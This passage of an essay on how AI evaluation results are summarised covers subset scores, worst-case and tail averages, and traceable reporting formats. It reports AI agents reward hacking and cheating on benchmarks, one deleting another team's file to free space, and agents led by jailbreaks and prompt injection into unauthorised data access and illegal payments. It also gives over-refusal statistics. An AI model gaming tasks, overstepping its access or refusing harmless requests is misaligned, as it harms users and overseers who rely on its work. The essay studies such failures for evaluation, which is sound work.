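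They also followed two versions of the open model OLMo 2 through training. After an early dip, HARMONY rose steadily while accuracy changed only slightly, so it can show changes that average accuracy doesn't. They recommend using it alongside subset scores, since it can't show which subset is weak.

### Choosing the subsets

Computing subset scores requires labeled items, and Burnell and colleagues concede that the labeling can take a lot of work. Treating each benchmark as one subset would avoid this work, but a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that 65.1% of BenchHub's English items fall outside their benchmarks' advertised subject areas.

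BenchHub uses a small language model to label items cheaply. On validation sets, the model labelled the subject correctly 87.1% of the time, the skill 96.7% and cultural specificity 98.6%. That is accurate enough for large categories, but labelling errors can distort the results more in small ones. Suppose a labelling program found 17 of the 20 items in A's weak subset and wrongly added 2% of the other 980, or about 20 items. The subset's measured failure rate would fall from 60% to about 28%.

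Whoever chooses the subsets can also change how the results look. If A's developer merged the weak subset with subset 1, the combined subset would have 19 failures in 720 items. The published table would then show failure rates of 2.6%, 2% and 5%. It would no longer show the 60% rate, even though A's answers were the same. A critic could instead keep dividing the data until some small subset looked bad by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

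Past failures can help developers choose which subsets to report. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on topics that appear rarely in training data. One study it cites found that open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. Another found that models were more likely to produce unsafe content in languages with little training data. A developer that breaks its safety results down by type of harm but not by language could therefore miss a known weakness.

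Uzunoğlu and colleagues mostly group items on which a model's predicted probabilities are similar, rather than choosing subsets by hand. But each model then gets different subsets, so two models can't be compared row by row. The method also needs probabilities that an outside tester may not be able to get for a commercial model. HARMONY also works with the same subsets for every model, which a program can form by grouping items with similar text. When the researchers tried this, comparisons between benchmarks came out much the same.

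### Searching for unlabelled weak subsets

Even an honest choice of subsets covers only those that somebody thought of. Medical imaging researchers use the term *hidden stratification* for a model's failure on a subset that nobody labelled. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) describes how a model could learn to associate an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays with a disease, and then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. A breakdown by age or sex might not reveal the problem, because the weak subset is sick patients whose X-rays lack the marking.

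*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OODSelect. Models that do better on data like their training data usually also do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different source. OODSelect searches for subsets of the OOD data on which those models do worse than the others.

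Here is an invented example with three models and 100 new images:

| | Familiar data | Group X (60 images) | Group Y (40 images) | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 69% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 74% |

Model 3 is the best on familiar data and on the new images as a whole, but the worst on group Y. The table makes this obvious because it already has a column for group Y. OODSelect has to find the group without any labels, in four steps:

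1. Train many models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar data that it hasn't seen.
2. Run every model on the new data, and record which items it gets right.
3. Decide how many items to select, S, and give each new item a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to make this quantity as small as possible: **correlation + λ(S − sum of weights)²**.
4. Test the selected items on models that played no part in the selection.

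The correlation is between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the selected items. The other term is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the number of selected items close to S. Fractional weights let a computer improve the selection gradually, since trying every possible subset would take far too long. The last step matters because a search through thousands of items could find some on which the better models did badly by chance.

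The largest subset relative to its dataset came from chest X-rays. Over all 71,433 images from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' performance on familiar data and on the new images was 0.86, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. On 55,000 of those images, selected by OODSelect, the correlation was −0.60. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect had found something other than difficult cases. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation varied widely in size between datasets, from 25,000 of 52,823 comments in a test of detecting toxic comments to only 250 of 3,929 images in PACS, a test of recognising objects in different artistic styles.

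Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This somewhat overstates the evidence. Those percentages are the sizes of subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or below. In these subsets, models that were better on average tended to do worse, but the best one did not necessarily come last.

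It is also unclear how well the method would work for frontier models. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, which is possible only with small models. An evaluator could perhaps use existing models instead, if item-level results were available for enough of them. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which handle both images and text, on the subsets they had found, and the correlations were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this doesn't show the models are robust, since the models may have trained on all of these public datasets, or on none of them.

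OODSelect also returns a list of items without explaining what they have in common. Medical records helped to explain the X-ray subset, but most datasets have no comparable records. Salaudeen and colleagues used AI models to describe the selected images, but the descriptions were unreliable. People may be unable to see some of the patterns that models rely on, and a subset based on such a pattern could appear in a results table only as a list of item numbers.

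## The case for reporting the worst result

A table of subset scores leaves readers to decide which row matters most. For someone guarding against deliberate misuse, it is usually the worst row. If a model refuses to help with 99 kinds of crime but helps with the hundredth, a criminal who is free to choose will pick that one, and the other refusals won't protect anyone. The argument is strongest when an attacker can pick the target and one failure does serious damage. It is weaker for accidents and for reversible harm.

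A public competition in March and April 2025 tested how well AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, resist attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it with AISI. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, a rate of 3.4%. But attackers beat every model at least once in every category of harm, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, and some attacks led to unauthorised access to data or illegal payments. The researchers warned that "a single successful exploit can compromise entire systems".

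A useful worst-result summary has to be a rate, because all 22 models would get the same mark if it recorded only whether anyone ever broke the model. There are several ways to compute such a rate.

### The maximum, worst-k and the tail average

Let rᵢₛ be a model's failure rate on subset i in setting s. The **maximum over settings** for subset i is the largest rᵢₛ across all settings. If a model fails 3% of requests when they arrive as single messages and 8% when the same requests are spread over a conversation, its maximum over these two settings is 8%. Taking the maximum over subsets as well gives the model's highest failure rate for any subset in any setting.

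The worst result should come only from settings that an attacker can reach. Anyone can hold a longer conversation, but an ordinary user can't normally switch off the developer's safeguards. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two settings. (They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in such findings.) An attacker can use whichever setting works better, so an average of the two would understate what an attacker can achieve.

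A maximum depends on one cell, which makes it jumpy. **Worst-k averaging** is steadier. It sorts the subsets from worst to best, so that r₍₁₎ is the highest failure rate, and averages the first k:

**worst-k = (r₍₁₎ + r₍₂₎ + … + r₍ₖ₎) / k**

With k = 1 this is the worst-subset score, and with k equal to the number of subsets it is the subset average.

The **tail average** covers a fixed share of the test items instead of a fixed number of subsets. An evaluator chooses a share q, say 5%, and takes items from the worst subset first, then the next worst, until they reach that share. The tail average is the failure rate among those items. If only part of the last subset is needed, that part is counted at the subset's average failure rate. Risk managers in finance use a similar measure, called expected shortfall, for the average loss on the worst days.

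For model A, the worst 5% of the 1,000 items is 50 items. These include all 20 items from subset 4, with 12 failures, and 30 items from subset 3, with a 5% failure rate, or 1.5 failures. The tail average is 13.5 / 50 = 27%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 subset | 60% | 5% |
| Worst 2 subsets | 32.5% | 5% |
| Worst 3 subsets | 22.3% | 5% |
| All 4 subsets (subset average) | 17% | 5% |
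| Worst 2% of items | 60% | 5% |
| Worst 5% of items | 27% | 5% |
| Worst 10% of items | 16% | 5% |
| All items (pooled average) | 2.7% | 5% |

The familiar averages are at the mild ends of two scales, and the worst-subset score is at the harsh end of both. An evaluator can also use points in between. A looks more dangerous than B at every value of k, and at every tail size up to about 42% of the items.

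Real models differ in the same way. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rt-LRM, a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It includes attacks meant to get harmful answers in categories such as violence and economic crime. The table below gives the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make a model misbehave, for three of the 26 models. The worst-category and worst-three figures cover five categories.

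| | o1 | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 38% | 36% | 30% |
| Worst category | 97% | 68% | 32% |
| Average of worst three | 51% | 52% | 31% |

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini perform almost equally overall. On the worst category o1 looks far worse, but on the worst three they are level again. The choice of k, the number of worst categories included, can therefore matter as much as the choice between an average and a maximum. Claude Sonnet 4, like model B, has much the same rate in every category, so its summary hardly depends on the method.

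Chen and colleagues also use k = 1, 3 and 5. In an appendix on differences in safety scores, they report a mean difference of −2.9 points, alongside −11.3 for worst-1, −8.2 for worst-3 and −6.5 for worst-5. All four numbers fit in one row of a table, and together they show that the mean comes from a few large drops.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

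**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Success rate per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% |
| 5% | 54% | 99% |

An attacker who makes a hundred attempts will probably break a model that resists 99% of attacks. According to The Decoder, in the 2025 competition's follow-up benchmark, a single attempt broke the models' rules in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded nearly every time. This roughly matches the formula, which turns a 20% success rate per attempt into 89% over ten attempts. These rates are far above the competition's 3.4%, presumably because the benchmark uses a curated set of attacks, while the competition counted every attempt.

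The same arithmetic applies to ordinary work, where the user needs every attempt to succeed. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time completes it eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. That may be acceptable to a person who checks the agent's work, but probably not to a company that lets it process refunds unsupervised.

### Why independence often fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, but neither assumption is usually true.

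Two agents can have the same average accuracy of 90% but differ in how consistently they complete each task. For example, agent X might always fail the same 10% of tasks, while agent Y has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. If a user gives each agent every task eight times, X gets 90% of the tasks right all eight times, but Y gets only 43%.

Attacks vary in the same way. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts. The true average chance is 43%, because in half of the scenarios the attack fails however many times it is tried. When scenarios differ, applying the formula to their average rate overstates the average chance of a break.

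Attackers can cause the opposite error. A person who sees a refusal can change the approach, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. A test that sends 100 prepared attacks in a fixed order leaves out this learning and could easily understate the danger. For both reasons, it is better to measure the rate over 15 or 100 attempts than to calculate it from the rate for one.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the contrast between X and Y central to how evaluators should test agents. The draft is a guide to running automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving each agent every task five times, and they measured reliability along four dimensions:

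- *consistency*, whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- *robustness*, whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults;
- *predictability*, whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds;
- *safety*, how often it breaks its constraints and how much harm results.

Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily from one model to the next, but an overall reliability score, which combined the first three dimensions, barely improved. The researchers call these results preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. Even so, the results are a reason not to infer reliability from a rising average.

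According to the comment, X's kind of failure is preferable because a developer who knows which tasks fail can fix the failures or keep the agent away from those tasks. That makes sense for accidents but is less clear for attacks, because a failure that recurs every time is also the most useful kind to an attacker, who can find it once and use it until the developer notices.

In its comment on the NIST draft, Princeton University also asks that evaluators report worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the mean. An accuracy score counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted production database as one failure each. The draft already mentions that high-stakes assessments may focus on worst-case behaviour, and Princeton wants it to go further. When the researchers read full records of agents' work on a customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violation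 was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an accuracy score would not have revealed.

### What Gray Swan's tracker counts

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks of risky behaviour. Two of its headline results are percentages that measure different things.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using. The benchmark score is the rate at which the agent games the task, so each run counts separately.

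The other benchmark measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Its score is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of a TechCrunch article. Gray Swan also charts this chance for one attack and for ten.

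| | Reward hacking | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate counts | runs in which the agent cheats | a break within 15 attacks |
| Lowest | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Highest | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

iAfrica gives Claude Opus 5.5 a reward-hacking rate of 4.1%. Next to Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection, that looks like a similar level of risk. But if runs were independent, 4.1% per run would mean a 47% chance of at least one case in 15 runs. In the other direction, 2.3% within 15 attacks works out at about one successful attack in 650, and 94.3% at about one in six. These conversions rely on the independence assumption, so they are only rough.

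A success rate over several attempts is easy to misstate as a rate per attempt. Faisal writes that attacks on Nemotron succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean that about 14 of the 15 succeeded, rather than at least one. A headline rate should include the number of attempts, as in "94.3% within 15 attacks".

Both scores average over scenarios, so neither is a worst-subset score. But Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so anyone can work out how a model did in the worst of the 11 reward-hacking environments. That figure would be very uncertain, since even over all the scenarios together, the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

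Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, though it sells private ones to developers. It found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is a good reason to publish rates at more than one attempt count.

### Two averages in FORTRESS

A model could get a perfect worst-subset score by refusing everything. Scale AI's *FORTRESS*, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety, reports two numbers to account for this. The requests cover three domains: weapons of mass destruction and explosives; political violence and terrorism; and crime and illicit finance. Human experts wrote the harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on a similar topic.

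Each harmful request comes with four to seven yes/no questions about whether the response contains usable information. Three language models answer each question, and the majority decides. A response's harm score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and the **average risk score** is the mean harm score over all harmful requests. The **over-refusal score** is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses.

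| | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Scale AI ranks models by the risk score and prints the over-refusal score in parentheses. On risk alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is slightly ahead of o3, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. Many buyers would prefer o3. A worst-result summary also needs an over-refusal score beside it, because otherwise models can rank well by refusing harmless requests.

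The risk score is still an average, taken over the questions within each response and then over all responses. Suppose every request had five questions. A model could score 20 by refusing four requests in five and answering the fifth in full, or by giving away one detail out of five every time. The first model gives complete instructions to anyone who makes enough requests, while the second never does. A tail average over responses distinguishes them, because the worst 5% of responses would score 100 for the first model and 20 for the second.

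The ranking doesn't show scores for the three domains either, so a reader who cares mainly about chemical weapons can't tell how a model did on them.

### Should thorough testers look worse?

The highest failure rate found can only stay the same or rise as a tester adds more tests. Some of the rise is real, because a wider search finds weaknesses that a narrow one misses, but some of it is luck. If a model fails exactly 5% of requests of every kind and is tested on four subsets of 20 items each, the chance that at least one subset shows a failure rate of 20% or more is about 6%. With 350 subsets, the chance is over 99%, so a developer who ran the larger test would almost certainly have to report a "worst" result at least four times the true rate. Statistical corrections exist for this, but a maximum reported alone doesn't include them.

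The incentive this creates is worse than the statistical error. Model A's developer could cut its worst-subset score from 60% to 5% by dropping subset 4 from the test. Developers would also have an incentive to make fewer attempts per test. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what developers published about prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published no such test for Gemini 3. If readers ranked the three by their highest published rate, Anthropic would be penalized for having tried 200 times, and Google would be left out of the ranking.

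Defenders of the worst result can answer much of this by fixing the tests in advance. If every model faces the same subsets and the same 15 attacks, testers no longer look worse for being more thorough. An independent tracker can enforce that, but a developer reporting on its own model can't. Untested subsets should stay blank, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, so that dropping one doesn't improve the score. Averaging the tail, such as the worst 5% of results, also helps. Adding hundreds of similar subsets keeps pushing up the maximum, but the tail average stabilizes because the tail grows with the test.

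In a later competition, NIST found that attacks developed against robust models tended to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A fixed set of attacks developed against less robust models would therefore make more robust models look safer than they are. Testers should include attacks developed against the most robust models, and replace attacks as developers learn to block them.

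Even with fixed tests, a worst-subset score doesn't show how often that kind of request occurs. Model A's 60% would be the same whether one request in 50 were dangerous or one in a million. This is a serious objection when failures are accidents. A company whose agent handles 10,000 jobs a day needs to know how many will go wrong, so it should weight each subset by how often such jobs arise. The objection is weaker when failures come from attackers, who send dangerous requests deliberately. But the number of attackers and what they could do with a success still matter.

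Different tests can also give different rates of misbehavior for the same model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, against 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so neither figure is wrong. One of CheatBench's researchers said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Reporting only the worst result across prompts would leave out that improvement, even though a company deploying the model could include the instruction in every prompt.

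The category with the highest failure rate also isn't necessarily the most harmful one. In Rt-LRM, o1's highest rate was 97%, for copyright violations, while o3-mini's was 68%, for self-harm, where o1's rate was 35%. On this evidence, o1 is the better choice for a service with vulnerable users, despite its higher maximum. A developer who leads with the worst result should therefore take the maximum within a group of comparably serious harms and name the category next to the number.

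## The case for summaries that can be traced to their evidence

Supporters of the fourth view accept that every headline leaves something out, but they want readers to be able to trace any number to the results behind it. Model A's developer could lead with 2.7%, as long as readers could go from there to the four subset rates, then to the 12 failures behind the 60% rate, and then to each prompt, the model's answer and the conditions of the run.

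Meta's LLaMA 65B shows why summaries should be traceable to their evidence. It had two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers had used different harnesses. Researchers at Hugging Face needed a lengthy investigation to explain such conflicts, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

### The Every Eval Ever record

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a standard file for evaluation results and maintain a public database of such files. Each record has up to five parts:

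- *source*: who produced the result, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a test log or from a paper or leaderboard;
- *model*: its name, and the online service or local software that ran it;
- *configuration*: settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer;
- *results*: each score, its scale, whether higher is better, and its uncertainty if known;
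- *items*: an optional second file with the prompt, answer and score for each item, and the tool calls if the model was working as an agent.

Stating the scale prevents some basic mistakes. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is 5.47 for Llama 2 7B if the tester divides the total error by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and 8.79 if they divide it by the number of words. If two papers each gave one of these figures and labeled it only "perplexity", they would appear to disagree about the same result.

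Few people would retype old results into a new format, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the logs of three harnesses: lm-evaluation-harness, Inspect, and Stanford's HELM. A program checks each record before it enters the database. Contributors can leave most fields blank, because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so both LLaMA scores stay, each with its own details. By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, though many of those benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

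The item file is the most useful part when two results conflict. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones, item by item. On one reasoning test, the open model Pythia had an official score of zero because all its recorded answers were empty. In the rerun, it gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. A reader who saw only the official average would have blamed the model for a fault in the run. On another benchmark, the two runs shared no items, even though both followed the same recipe, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows.

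One summary of the database also shows how figures can mislead when they are separated from their evidence. Batzner and colleagues give two figures for how often a result names the platform that ran the model. It is about 2% of all results, or 27% if each of the 31 reporting formats counts equally. For temperature, they give 23%, with formats counted equally. IBM Research reports that the platform appears 2% of the time and the temperature less than 25% of the time, which makes temperature look about ten times better documented. But the 2% is a share of all results, while the 23% counts formats equally. With formats counted equally for both, the platform is reported slightly more often than temperature, at 27%.

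### Releasing the results for every item

In an Every Eval Ever record, the item file is optional. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that developers and researchers should publish item-level results by default, wherever law and ethics allow. Every benchmark test already produces this data, but testers routinely discard it after computing the averages.

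The paper's main argument is that an average can't show whether the benchmark itself works. It compares 66 older models on MMLU with 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro. The newer models tended to score higher, even though MMLU-Pro is the harder test. These models may have been more capable, or they may have seen the questions in training, and the averages look the same either way.

Evaluators can use item-level results to find questions that may be faulty, which they can't do with only a total score for each model. Psychometricians, who study how to design tests, check whether each item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If most weak models get an item right and most strong models get it wrong, the answer key may well be wrong, and somebody should read the question.

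Jiang and colleagues built the OpenEval archive to show that such releases are feasible. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry keeps the original question separate from the text the model received, so a reader can check whether a harness changed the wording. Coverage is uneven, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

Publishing item-level results would also make the dispute over averages much less important. A reader who has A's 1,000 marked answers and their subset labels can quickly compute the pooled average, the subset average, the worst-subset score or a tail average. If A's developer merged the weak subset with a large one, a critic could separate them again. However, future models may train on published items, which is one reason developers keep some items secret.

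### The four signals in Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues built their Evaluation Cards on the Every Eval Ever database. The cards add four signals about how far a reader can rely on each score, and benchmark descriptions that a language model drafts from papers and dataset pages.

The **reproducibility** check flags a result if any required setting is missing. Each result needs a recorded temperature and maximum answer length, and a test of an agent also needs the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. These requirements are minimal, since a tester who knew only the temperature and maximum length would still struggle to repeat most tests.

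**Completeness** measures how much of a benchmark's documentation is filled in, across 28 fields such as its goals, scoring method and known limitations. The score is the average over all 28 fields, where a filled field counts as 1, an empty one as 0, and a field with several parts as the fraction of those parts that are filled in. A benchmark with 20 full fields, one half-full field and seven empty ones would score 20.5 / 28, or 73%.

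**Provenance** covers who reported the score, whether anyone else has reported it too, and which risks are associated with the benchmark.

**Comparability** is a check for conflicting scores. The card flags a result if

**(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05**

One comparison is between setups and the other is between reporting parties. GPT-5's MATH-500 scores differ by up to 14.2 points, well above the threshold.

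Readers can view the signals in two modes. The default summary mode is for regulators and other non-specialists. If the settings are missing, it displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The research mode lists the missing fields and, where scores conflict, the settings that differ. Both modes use the same records, and neither gives grades or pass marks.

### What the audit found

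Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Lack at least one field needed to repeat the test | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Have only one reporting party | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Have scores that differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 metric groups with several reporting organisations |

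The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%. For tests of agents, no result included the evaluation plan or the limits. On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields on average, and developers filled in none.

These figures are damning, but they cover only what is in the database. A developer might publish its sampling temperature in an appendix that nobody has copied into the database, and the audit would count it as missing. The database also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

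The 51.9% figure needs the most careful interpretation. Scores could be compared directly in only 181 groups, and 94 of those exceeded the threshold. Among the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed a conflict. This rate is presumably so much lower because most of those pairs had no metric on which the scores could be compared. The 51.9% therefore doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

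The 5% threshold is also the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items, and two organisations each test it once under identical conditions. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 44% of the time by chance. On a benchmark with 10,000 such items, a four-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the card wouldn't flag it. The threshold is particularly weak for safety tests, where failure rates are often low. If one organisation reported a failure rate of 0.5% and another reported 5%, the card wouldn't flag the tenfold difference.

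Mistakes in matching names could distort the results too. Different sources write the same benchmark's name in different ways, so a program has to decide which names belong together. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, it was right 77.4% of the time. If the program treats two benchmarks as one, it can create a conflict that doesn't exist. If it splits one benchmark in two, a score reported by two parties can look like two scores reported by one party each. Both errors would make public reporting look worse than it is. The program is more accurate on model names, at 98.3%, but these can still mislead. One of the conflicts on MMLU-Pro is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2". Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these may well be scores for different models.

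Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as evidence of a good test. MMLU-Pro's documentation fills 26 of the 28 fields, but 98% of its 5,079 results lack a setting needed to repeat them.

A bigger limitation for safety testing is that none of the four signals compares subsets with one another. If A's developer documented everything and an outside tester got the same results, A's card would have no warning about the subset with a 60% failure rate.

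### NIST's measurement trees

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at NIST, proposes the measurement tree, a format that includes the steps between the subsets and the headline result. The data are at the bottom, and each node above has a score and a stated rule for computing it from the nodes directly below.

The score at the top of a tree depends on the rule each node uses to combine scores, as well as on the data. For example, the data points 1, 3, 2 and 2 can be grouped into two pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 2). If every node uses the mean, both pairs score 2, and so does the top node. If every node uses the maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the top node scores 3. Different nodes in the same tree can also use different rules.

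NIST tried this in a pilot called ARIA, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three tasks: discussing TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. In model testing, the applications answered scripted prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make them break their rules, and in field testing, people used them normally. Experts then labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

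NIST put all the answers on a risk scale from 0 to 10 and combined them in four steps:

1. Combine the answers to each question into a question score.
2. Combine the question scores into one score for the experts and one for the testers.
3. Average those two scores to get a score for each kind of test.
4. Take the highest of the three test scores as the overall score.

The first two steps mostly use means, with medians for some of the field-testing data. Here are the scores that NIST (2025) published for one meal-planning application:

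| | Experts | Testers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| Overall (maximum) | | | 6.30 |

A reader who sees only the 6.30 would conclude that the application carries a moderate risk. The top node shows that the whole score comes from model testing, and that people who used the application in the normal way rated it much better. The model-testing node shows five question scores that range from 4.24 to 9.00 and average 6.30, with the worst for basic functionality. The individual labels under those scores came from a script of only eight prompts, mostly variations on a request for hamburgers and hot dogs.

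So the headline depends on very little data. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several reasons why model testing and field testing might disagree. Users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The tree doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does let a reader see the disagreement.

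The trees don't yet include uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models. NIST is working on ways to carry uncertainty up the tree and on weighting the questions. In September 2026, it published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

Greenberg and colleagues also define one tree as lower than another when both have the same structure and rules and the first scores no higher than the second at every node. By this standard, neither A nor B is safer, because A fails less often in subsets 1 and 2 but more often in subset 4. This result is accurate, but it is not much help to someone who has to choose between them.

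### Model A's results as a traceable summary

A's developer could borrow from all three designs. Suppose it had planned to test A on single messages and on long conversations, but had time only for the single messages. Its summary might look like this:

| | What a reader sees first | What a reader can open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled failure rate | 27 of 1,000 items (2.7%) | The count and rate for each subset |
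| Worst subset | Subset 4: 12 of 20 items (60%) | The 20 prompts, answers and verdicts |
| Coverage | Single messages: 4 of 4 subsets. Long conversations: 0 of 4 | The eight planned cells, four of them blank |
| Setting | Safeguards on, one run per item | The harness, temperature and maximum answer length |
| Source | The developer's own test, with no outside result | Who ran the test, and when |

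To get from the headline to the failures, a reader would start at the safety test, then go to subset 4, its failure rate, the result for single messages with safeguards on, and finally items 981 to 1,000.

The second line makes the biggest difference to the comparison. B's summary would have 5% on both of the first two lines, so anyone comparing the models would see that A's problem is concentrated in one place. The count also shows that the 60% comes from only 20 items. Someone who opened those items could check whether the 12 failures were detailed instructions or minor slips, and whether the 20 prompts were one request in 20 wordings.

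The coverage line makes it harder to hide a bad subset by dropping it, because readers who see "3 of 4 subsets" would ask about the missing one. This works only if the developer published its plan before the test. Otherwise, the developer could remove the bad subset from the plan too and report "3 of 3". Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but in the audit it was empty for every benchmark.

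### Readers who stop at the first line

One objection is that few people will open the underlying evidence. In *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, from GovCIO Media & Research, Mark Przybocki of NIST says the trees let evaluators zoom in on specific behaviours or out to a high-level score. But a busy reader sees the high-level score, so whoever chooses that score still decides what most people notice. If NIST had used a mean instead of a maximum at the top of the tree, the meal planner would have scored 4.16 instead of 6.30 from the same evidence.

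It would be optimistic to assume that ordinary readers will work their way down from a summary to the individual items. Evaluation Cards have a plain-language summary mode partly because policy experts told Reuel and colleagues that people in their field have little time to piece together technical details. The interviewees generally liked the cards, and one called the time they saved "huge". But the researchers interviewed only about a dozen people, whom they found through their own networks, and systematic tests of how people use the cards are still to come.

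Most readers don't have to check the evidence themselves. If one journalist, competitor or auditor opens subset 4 and reports the 60% figure, everyone else can read about it. Hugging Face's work on the LLaMA scores helped people who never looked at a test log. A developer that expects such checks also has less reason to choose a flattering headline figure, since anyone could recompute it and publish the result.

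This protection works, but slowly. A launch announcement gets most of its attention in the first few days, and checking thousands of items takes longer. The protection also depends on outsiders taking an interest in the model, and 98.2% of the pairs in the audit had only one reporting party. A less popular model could keep a misleading headline for years, even though all the evidence against it is public.

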